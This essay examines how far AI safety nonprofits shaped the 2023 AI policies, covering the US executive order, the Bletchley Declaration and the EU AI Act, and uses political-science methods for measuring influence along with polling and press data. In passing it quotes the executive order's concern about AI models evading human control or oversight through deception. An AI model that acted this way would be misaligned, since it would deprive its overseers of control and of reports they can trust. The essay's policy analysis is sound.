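# How much of 2023's AI policy can be attributed to AI safety nonprofits

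## The four policy outcomes of 2023 and the explanations offered for them

In the second half of 2023, governments in Washington, London and Brussels produced four policies for the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. In July, the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In November, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. In December, EU negotiators agreed on rules for foundation models as part of the AI Act. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term in EU texts is general-purpose AI.

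For years, a few nonprofits had argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that governments should prepare for it. By the end of 2023, parts of that argument had appeared in official texts, but people dispute whether the nonprofits put them there. Several journalists and politicians, most of them hostile to these groups, say the nonprofits played a large part. Others attribute the policies to the AI companies, public alarm, or officials who would have acted anyway.

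### What governments adopted

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced the voluntary commitments of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, a group that included the main American frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general AI models). The eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) included testing models before release, partly by independent experts and with attention to biological and cyber risks; protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and providing some way, such as a watermark, for users to recognise AI-generated content. The commitments were not backed by law, and a note by the law firm Jones Day, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described them as "non-binding".

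President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, so most of the duties in this one fell on agencies. Its eight guiding principles, set out in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cover safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The order also required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government, according to White & Case's *Guardians of the AI Galaxy* (2023). A compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training, above which a rule applies) helped determine which models were covered. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.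 In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it.

The Bletchley Declaration came out on 1 November, the first day of a two-day AI Safety Summit hosted by the British government. The signatories included both the United States and China, as the UK government (2023) stressed at the time. The declaration is not binding. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and look forward to meeting again, but they accept no duty with a deadline and create no body to enforce one. The summit's other products included safety policies that seven companies published at the British government's request.

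The EU's foundation-model rules are part of the AI Act, a much larger law that mostly concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or biometric identification. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political deal on the night of 8 December (Breton 2023) after 37 hours of talks. Under the terms in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead, but Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

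The December deal was not legally binding, since both institutions still had to adopt the text, which they did in 2024. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to IRIS Merlin's *Early application of the AI Act*. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Act is the only one of the four outcomes that places AI developers under legal duties today.

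### Four explanations

The best-known version of the nonprofit explanation appeared about two weeks before the executive order, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It claimed that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that the network around them was pushing policymakers to put an "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda. Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story in *Fortune*, called the influence covert, a strong word for a funder that publishes its grants on its website. More importantly, a fellow's placement in a Senate office is evidence of access, but it doesn't by itself show how any policy would have been different without the fellow.

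Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Besides AI, it has funded malaria vaccine trials, housing reform and campaigns for farm animals. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed that from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, it had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security.

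Much of this work draws on effective altruism, a movement and field of research that tries to find how to do the most good for a given effort. Its followers look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, which leads some to malaria nets and others to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want even when they become more capable than humans. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes Coefficient Giving as a foundation inspired by effective altruism. It also mentions people who helped start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the movement has had members in the companies as well as the nonprofits.

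The second explanation is that the frontier labs shaped the policies. They certainly had access, since President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, about ten weeks before the voluntary commitments. After the summit, two fellows of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that talk about AI governance had moved "sharply toward existential or catastrophic risk" since ChatGPT, partly because of the influence of American technology companies. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray (2023) added a motive in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*. They said that distant dangers are easier for many countries to agree on than copyright or election disinformation, and that they make for good press and a better share price. This is a judgement by informed observers, who offered no documents to support it.

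The labs' own statements are hard to interpret as evidence of influence. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) welcomed the order's new work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, as "in line with our previous calls". Anthropic had asked for this work, but so had others, and a company can welcome a policy it did nothing to bring about.

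A third explanation is that ChatGPT frightened the public, or at least caught its attention, and that politicians responded. There is fairly clear evidence of ChatGPT's influence in the EU, where CICERO's *AI Act* attributes the significant changes made to the proposal in June 2023 to the growing use of generative AI and foundation models. But growing use doesn't establish that the public was alarmed, and legislators might simply have tried the chatbot and noticed that their draft barely covered it.

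Another explanation is the officials' own earlier work. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the member states settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). That was within a week of ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have had much influence. In the United States, NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk six months before the July commitments, as the privacy group EPIC points out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House listed more precedents in its July fact sheet, including a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an order against algorithmic discrimination.

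An administration has an interest in presenting its record as one continuous plan, so the list deserves some skepticism. It is still good evidence that governments were going to act on AI, but weaker evidence that they were going to talk about catastrophe, because most of the earlier American steps concerned bias, discrimination and consumer protection.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap. For example, VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nonprofits can also influence officials indirectly, by raising public alarm that officials then respond to.

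### One question or four

"Did the nonprofits cause it?" can mean at least four things about any of these policies:

1. Would it have happened at all? (occurrence)
2. Would it have happened when it did? (timing)
3. Would it have described the problem in the same way? (framing)
4. Would it have contained the same rules? (provisions)

The European Commission proposed the AI Act about nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, so the EU was already on course to regulate AI in some form before any campaign of 2023 began. But the Council listed the rules on high-impact general-purpose models among the elements added since that proposal. Whether the nonprofits caused the AI Act and whether they caused its rules on general-purpose models may therefore have opposite answers.

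In July, the White House said it was already developing an executive order on AI. The president signed it two days before the Bletchley summit, which Vice President Harris attended. If someone had persuaded the White House merely to finish before the summit, they would have affected only when the order was signed.

The Bletchley Declaration is the natural example of influence on framing. One paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy and transparency, which had concerned the field of AI ethics for a decade. The next covers the most advanced models and mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A summit on AI could easily have produced the first paragraph without the second. "Alignment" in this sense is a term from research that the safety nonprofits and their funders had supported for years, though by 2023 the labs used it too.

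Provisions are the most specific of the four outcomes. Executive Order 14110 defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and it gives three examples of such tasks. The first two, helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, are familiar from national security policy. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". AI safety researchers write about this sort of danger, so it is reasonable to ask who suggested including it. A group might deserve considerable credit for that clause even if it deserves none for the existence of the order.

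### Who counts as a safety nonprofit

Here, an AI safety nonprofit is a nonprofit whose main aim in AI is to reduce catastrophic or extinction-level risk. Two examples are the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May. Open Philanthropy also qualifies, although it funds work in other areas, because the definition covers only an organisation's aims in AI.

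Four other bodies are harder to classify. One is the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s, chiefly on defence. Reducing catastrophic AI risk is not its main aim, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, and filed the gift under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Matheny spent the money more broadly than that category suggests, on a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

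Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is similar in that it started with a large Open Philanthropy grant and works largely on China, computer chips and national security. Matheny links the two organizations. In *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), Open Philanthropy praised his earlier work at CSET and in the White House. His advice to the government in 2023 could therefore be attributed to a nonprofit, to a funder, or to the ordinary exchange between government and think tanks.

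The Center for Humane Technology belongs partly to the safety camp and partly to the older technology-ethics one. It became known for criticising the way social media companies' products hold people's attention, and it took up AI in much the same spirit, but in 2023 its founders warned about catastrophic risks as well as nearer harms. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, has aims that fit the definition, but it is close to the labs. Its researchers have written papers with lab staff, and some have gone on to work at the labs. If a GovAI proposal became policy, the labs could claim part of the credit.

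This matters most clearly in the case of RAND and the executive order. In September 2024 a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) asserted that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order, especially Section 4, on safety and security. The letter is partisan (it complains of "woke AI") and was meant to discredit the order. But it also records that Matheny had said openly, days before the signing, that RAND helped the White House with the draft. A RAND spokesperson later described a smaller role, saying RAND had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported a larger one.

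Even if the larger account is right, how much credit the safety nonprofits get for Section 4 depends on how they are defined. They get little direct credit on the narrow definition, because it excludes RAND, and a great deal on a wide definition that includes every recipient of Open Philanthropy's AI money. A third definition, based on personal conviction, is the one Politico relied on when it described Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists. By that definition, RAND's advice counts because of who gave it.

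The wide definition makes it easy to assume that the money produced the advice, which is what needs to be shown. Matheny had worked on technology and security in government before he ran RAND, and the White House might well have consulted him there without any grant. The narrow definition leaves out influence that a funder exercises through other institutions, which is how funders normally work. It is therefore better to assess the nonprofits' influence on the order both with and without RAND, so that the choice of definition doesn't decide the answer.

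## How influence on a policy decision is tested

Political scientists have spent some seventy years studying whether farm lobbies, oil companies and trade unions change policy, without settling on a unit of measurement for influence. They mostly agree, though, that a group has influence when its wishes help cause the result. A group may therefore have had no influence even though it got what it wanted, if the result was coming anyway, and it may have had a lot of influence despite losing, if it prevented something worse.

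### Three ways of measuring influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compared three methods. The most common is process tracing, in which the researcher finds out what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded, whether the text of the decision changed and whether the group was pleased with it. Using this method, Maria Green Cowles credited the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, with helping to get the Single European Act passed in the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

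A researcher using process tracing knows a single case well enough to weigh rival explanations. But lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence, and a strict researcher may mistake a missing record for a lack of influence. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence. The method also relies on interviews, in which lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials have reason to deny it.

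To measure attributed influence, researchers ask groups to rate their own influence or each other's, or ask outside experts to rate them all. This takes little work, and the answers can reflect every channel of influence, including quiet ones, but they measure reputation. When Dür and a colleague looked at European trade policy, NGOs complained that business ran it, and business lobbyists complained about the power of the NGOs. A group may exaggerate its role to please its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and the opponents may exaggerate it to start a backlash. The Senate committee letter that attributed an "outsized role" in the executive order to RAND came from opponents, so the claim may be exaggerated, but it could still be true.

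Preference attainment, the remaining method, compares the outcome with what each group asked for, without examining the process that led to it. The closer the match, the more influence the group is credited with. Influence should affect the outcome whatever route it took, so this method can detect secret lobbying that process tracing misses. When it errs, it typically overestimates influence, because a group may get what it asked for when the public or the officials themselves wanted the same thing.

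It can also understate the influence of groups with extreme demands. Dür makes this criticism of a variant that compares actors in pairs and scores them by who ended up nearer the outcome, which doesn't measure how far either actor moved it. None of the four policies of 2023 contains the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for, so the letter fails when scored by closeness, even if it moved governments part of the way. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of a group's success also differ according to whether the researcher takes into account the reversion point, meaning what would have applied with no new policy.

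Process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so Dür suggests using the two methods together. He admits that this leaves the researcher without an answer when the two results disagree.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing also needs a way to tell strong evidence from weak. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges evidence by how certain and how unique the explanation's prediction of it is. A prediction is more certain the more likely we are to see the evidence if the explanation is right, and more unique the less likely it is that something else would have produced that evidence.

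A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true, but that could also be true if the claim is false. A murder suspect, for example, must have been in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but if he was, so were millions of other people. The claim that the campaigns of 2023 made the EU decide to regulate AI fails a hoop test, because the Commission had already proposed the AI Act. The narrower claim that they produced the act's rules on general-purpose models passes. This is very little support for it, because anything else that happened before negotiators added those rules would pass too, including the release of ChatGPT.

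A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shooting is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect seen without one may still be guilty. The closest thing to a public example from 2023 is the RAND president's remark that RAND had helped with the draft of the executive order. The remark would be odd if RAND had taken no part, but it is strong evidence only that RAND took part. Showing that a nonprofit was the source of the order's clause on models that evade human control would require something like a dated memo proposing the clause before any White House draft contained it, and no similar proposal from anyone else.

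People can disagree about whether a piece of evidence is a smoking gun. Some historians treat a December 1912 meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders as proof that the German elite was plotting a war. Others reply that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean. What think tank heads say can be disputed too, because they have reasons to exaggerate their access to policymakers.

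Van Evera has two more categories. Doubly decisive evidence, such as a bank camera's film of the robbers' faces, can prove a suspect either guilty or innocent, but it is rare. Most evidence is what he calls a straw in the wind, which only shifts the balance a little. Missing records usually fall into this category. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Sceptics point out that nobody's diary or private letters mention such a plan, and the believers answer that good conspirators don't write things down. The two sides disagree about how likely a conspiracy was to leave a trace. The same issue arises with advice to the White House. Its absence from the archive means little if it would have been given by phone, but a good deal more if it would have come from a group that publishes everything it sends to governments.

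### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the standard account of why advocates may shape a policy's contents without being the reason it exists. He described policymaking as three streams that run mostly separately: problems that people worry about, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of personnel. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the policy window as an often brief chance to join the three.

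According to SuperSummary's study guide to Kingdon's book, a policy window opens when a compelling problem appears or when something happens in politics, such as the arrival of a new administration. The guide does not list a good proposal as a cause. People with a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, keep it ready and wait for a window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that they may be visible, like lobbyists and campaigners, or hidden, like analysts and academics. Kingdon thought that prominent people such as the president mostly decide which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists mostly decide which options are considered.

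An official with a few months to produce an AI order doesn't have time to design a good testing regime or compute threshold before attention moves on, so they will probably use a proposal that already exists. Whoever wrote it may then determine much of what the government adopts, even though the government would have adopted something anyway. The reverse can also happen, when a campaign frightens politicians into acting but they adopt somebody else's proposal.

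The theory's weakness is that people generally recognise a policy window after a policy has passed. It now looks obvious that ChatGPT opened one, partly because we know what followed.

### What studies of lobbying have found

Case studies of influence tend to pick famous fights. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tried to avoid this by drawing a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists were working on. They chose organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue to cross their desk. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years.

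At the end of the four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52 percent of the time, about what chance would produce, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

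One reason is that a rich side usually attracts a rich opponent. Resources were badly unbalanced on only 19 issues. On seven of those, the defenders of existing policy had far more resources, and they kept the policy in place on six. On the other twelve, the side seeking change was much richer, and policy changed on five. The book takes these results as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced, but five in twelve is almost exactly the rate of change across the whole sample. In a statistical model that allowed for other factors, a large resource advantage raised the challengers' chance of some change within two years from 17 to 32 percent, though the effect was gone after four years.

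The government's own position mattered far more. In the model, existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. About 40 percent of the advocates in the study were officials. In one case, AIDS activists and human rights groups wanted to let African countries use generic versions of patented drugs. The drug companies had more resources and Congress dropped the idea, but President Clinton agreed with the activists and adopted it by executive order.

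If this pattern held in 2023, then once the White House wanted an AI policy, it was likely to get one whichever outside groups were in favour. A large grant budget would also be weak evidence of influence. The study supports few conclusions beyond these, because it covers issues in one country that mostly involved Congress, and it records which side won. It provides little evidence about who wrote a particular clause, where a well-prepared specialist might matter most.

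Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt considered the question from the funder's perspective in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, both long, well funded and carefully planned. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

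"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" describes politics as having "foggy chains of causality". Many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing a law, but no success belongs to one organisation, and work that one group pays for often benefits another. The paper advises funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants, or an organisation's general ability to adapt, rather than single projects. Similarly, it should be easier to say whether the safety nonprofits mattered as a field in 2023 than to divide the credit between the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The paper also advises funders to ask whether a policy lasts. By that standard, the executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months, was a smaller success than it seemed at the time.

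### The attributable share

All of these methods help with one estimate, which is how likely the outcome would have been if the cause had been absent. The attributable share turns that estimate into a number:

**attributable share = 1 − P(outcome without the cause) / P(outcome with the cause)**

Epidemiologists use the same ratio to estimate what fraction of lung cancer among smokers is due to smoking. If smokers got a disease three times as often as otherwise identical non-smokers, smoking would account for two thirds of the smokers' cases.

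Suppose the chance that a government would issue some kind of order on AI was 0.93 with the nonprofits active and would have been 0.90 without them. These probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. The share attributable to the nonprofits is 1 − 0.90/0.93, or about 3 percent, because in 90 of every 93 possible histories with an order, the government would have issued one anyway.

Suppose one clause in that order had a 0.60 chance of appearing with the nonprofits and a 0.25 chance without them. The share attributable to the nonprofits is then 1 − 0.25/0.60, or about 58 percent. On these made-up figures, someone who says the nonprofits hardly mattered to the order and someone who says they were responsible for the clause are both right, because the order and the clause are different outcomes.

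The formula's result depends on the outcome's probability without the nonprofits, which nobody can observe. Van Evera points out that every prediction about what would have happened otherwise rests on a theory, even if the person making it hasn't noticed. If the clause had a 40 percent chance without the nonprofits, because career officials were fairly likely to think of it themselves, the share falls from 58 percent to 33 percent. The formula can also make a small effect look large. Raising an outcome's chance from 1 percent to 2 percent gives a share of 50 percent, although the outcome remained very unlikely.

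### When causes overlap

The shares need not add up to 100%, so a small share for the nonprofits doesn't imply a large one for the labs or the public. The table below again uses invented probabilities, this time for a clause that both the nonprofits and the frontier labs might press for.

| Who presses for the clause | If either alone is enough | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and labs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
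| Nonprofits only | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Labs only | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Share of nonprofits** | 0% | 83% |
| **Share of labs** | 0% | 83% |
| **Share of the two together** | 83% | 83% |

The middle column shows overdetermination. Either the nonprofits or the labs would get the clause in without the other, so each has a share of zero, even though the clause would probably not exist if both were absent. In the right-hand column, the clause fails if either is removed, so each has a share of 83 percent and the shares add up to 166 percent.

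Evidence for one cause is not automatically evidence against another. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) draws on the political scientist Sherry Zaks's distinction between explanations that exclude each other and "coincident" explanations, which operate independently towards the same result. Confirming one coincident explanation doesn't test the other. For example, a leaked email in which a lab asked the White House for a testing requirement would be good evidence of the lab's influence, but would leave the case for the nonprofits' influence roughly unchanged.

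One cause can also act through another. A nonprofit might persuade a lab to support the clause, and the lab might then persuade the government. If the clause's chance would drop from 0.60 to 0.25 without either one, each has a share of 58 percent. The shares add up to 117 percent because the same influence passed through both and is counted twice.

If a nonprofit's work led a lab to lobby for a policy, the nonprofit can deserve some credit even when the lab's lobbying was enough to get the policy adopted. A counterfactual test removes the nonprofit's work and its effects, including the lab's position, and leaves the other causes unchanged. Likewise, if an open letter alarms the public and that alarm influences a minister, a test of the letter's influence has to remove the alarm it caused.

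The lab's goals before the nonprofit approached it therefore matter, but they are hard to establish when the two were always close, as Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were.

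## Polls, press coverage and open letters as evidence of public alarm

If ChatGPT alarmed the public and politicians responded to that alarm, the nonprofits' 2023 campaigns may have been just another result of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT first brought interest and investment into generative AI, and that concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, came afterwards.

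A good test would compare public opinion before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, during the following winter, when neither of the two big open letters on AI risk had appeared, and after the second letter was published on 30 May 2023. The winter reading matters most because it would show ChatGPT's effect without the letters. Neither of the two most useful American poll series includes a poll from that winter.

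### What the polls recorded

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. YouGov (2023), a commercial pollster, began asking Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The YouGov column combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

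| Survey date | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | – |
| 3 April 2023 | – | 46% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | – | 43% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | – |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
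| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | – |

Pew's December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, so it roughly measures opinion before the chatbot. Concern about AI had barely changed over the previous year. By August 2023 it had risen 14 points, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows a rise of 13 to 16 points in every age group.

The release of GPT-4, both open letters and the White House's voluntary commitments all came between those two surveys. The jump is good evidence that the public became more worried in the first half of 2023, but it can't be used to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the campaigns. Pew also didn't ask what people were concerned about. Job loss was already one of the top reasons in 2021, according to McClain and Park, and this series counts people afraid of losing their jobs together with people afraid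 of a machine takeover.

YouGov first asked about extinction twelve days after the date on the pause letter, so it has no figure from before the campaigns began. In that poll of 20,810 adults, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question in November with 1,989 adults, the figures were 18 and 25 percent. The combined fall of three points is not much more than sampling error could produce in a poll of that size. But the Center for AI Safety had published its extinction statement between the two polls, and months of coverage had followed. If these had noticeably increased the public's fear of extinction, the second poll should have shown a rise.

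The figure seems to drift by several points for reasons that have little to do with the letters. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported that it had dropped to 36 percent by the end of 2024. That drop could mean that the pause letter caused a spike in April and the extinction statement kept the figure from falling faster, but it was back at 43 percent in June 2025, when neither letter was news.

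Small changes in wording matter more than any of these movements. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. It is easy to agree that something "could someday" happen. In YouGov's April 2023 follow-up, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

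### Press and search attention

News and search data cover shorter intervals than polls, and they show fairly clearly that AI became a big story before either letter. Columbia Journalism Review, using the Media Cloud database of online news, dated the takeoff in ChatGPT coverage to January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed announced plans to use ChatGPT for its content and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Techdirt's *2023*, the critic's history, likewise traces the growth of press alarm to a New York Times story that Microsoft's chief technology officer called one of the most read in the paper's history.

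Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, measured the change on a larger scale. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The monthly average went from 132 articles to 842, a bit more than a sixfold rise. (Their abstract claims tenfold, which these averages don't support.)

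They then used software that labels the kind of situation a phrase describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the share of "warning" labels tripled. Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase concerned fraud, cheating and other specific abuses, but mentions of vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

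Ryazanov and colleagues are careful not to attribute this change to ChatGPT. Their second period ran to 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, two months of argument about it, and the first two days of the extinction statement. A report about experts warning of AI would count towards the "warning" label, which tripled, whether a chatbot or a nonprofit had prompted the warning.

Interest in existential risk followed a different timetable, rising rapidly in spring 2023 and later falling back, according to *Attention on existential risk from AI*, whose author works in AI governance and leans towards the safety camp. The post attributes the rise largely to the release of GPT-4 on 14 March and four later events: the pause letter, an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown of AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about AI, and the extinction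 statement. Safety nonprofits organised the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Yudkowsky co-founded another safety nonprofit.

This suggests that OpenAI's products made AI a major public subject, and that the nonprofits played a considerable part in making extinction one of the things people discussed about it. The nonprofits' part is less certain, because the pause letter is dated only eight days after GPT-4's release. A new model that could pass for a competent office worker might have set off talk of extinction without any letter.

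Sweden provides a small check on how far the extinction theme spread. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023. After ChatGPT, pieces about near-term risks increased most, and pieces about long-term or existential risk rose only modestly. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people in industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. One of the 11 accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, and it appeared in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. Seventy-four articles from one country can't settle much, but no politician or NGO representative wrote any of the long-term pieces, even though Max Tegmark, who took the initiative for the letter, is a familiar expert in the Swedish national media.

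### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. The letter also asked for measures separate from the pause, including AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking, certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

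The first reports focused on the proposed pause and who had signed the letter. Fortune (2023) led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute's website now lists 31,810.

The signatures on the pause letter are weaker evidence of fear than they look. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with signatories, most of them early ones. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and some didn't think a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. They signed because they agreed with its general direction and had their own worries about current AI. A minister who took the list as a count of experts expecting catastrophe would have been wrong, but that mistake could still have influenced policy.

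The public liked the idea of a pause more than the AI ethics researchers did. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Rethink, a research group within effective altruism, surveyed 2,407 Americans and found that 59 percent supported one. Critics accused some signatories of trying to hold back competitors and others of ignoring harms that AI was already causing. No government adopted a pause, which suggests that public support, at least of the kind people give in an online survey, didn't decide policy that spring.

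### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach two months later. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't call for a law, an agency or a pause, which must have made it much easier to sign. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and to let people who took the danger seriously see how many others did. A launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, was more open about the political aim, which was the hope of moving extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss.

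The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the chief executives of the three leading AI labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

Journalists covering the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk focused on who had signed it. Germany's DW ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and the Los Angeles Times ran *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), which also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Neither headline names the nonprofit. The same sentence probably would not have reached the front of either site if only the center's staff had signed it.

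The nonprofit still did more than lend its name to the statement. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for Australia's ABC, Michael Vincent reported that the nonprofit released it "after convincing major industry players to come out publicly". The nonprofit said in its press release that it had verified signatures by email or personal contact. The heads of three competing companies would have found it awkward to draft a joint warning about their own product, but an outside body with no product could ask each of them to sign. The event probably needed both causes, as in the case in the earlier table of invented probabilities where neither is enough alone.

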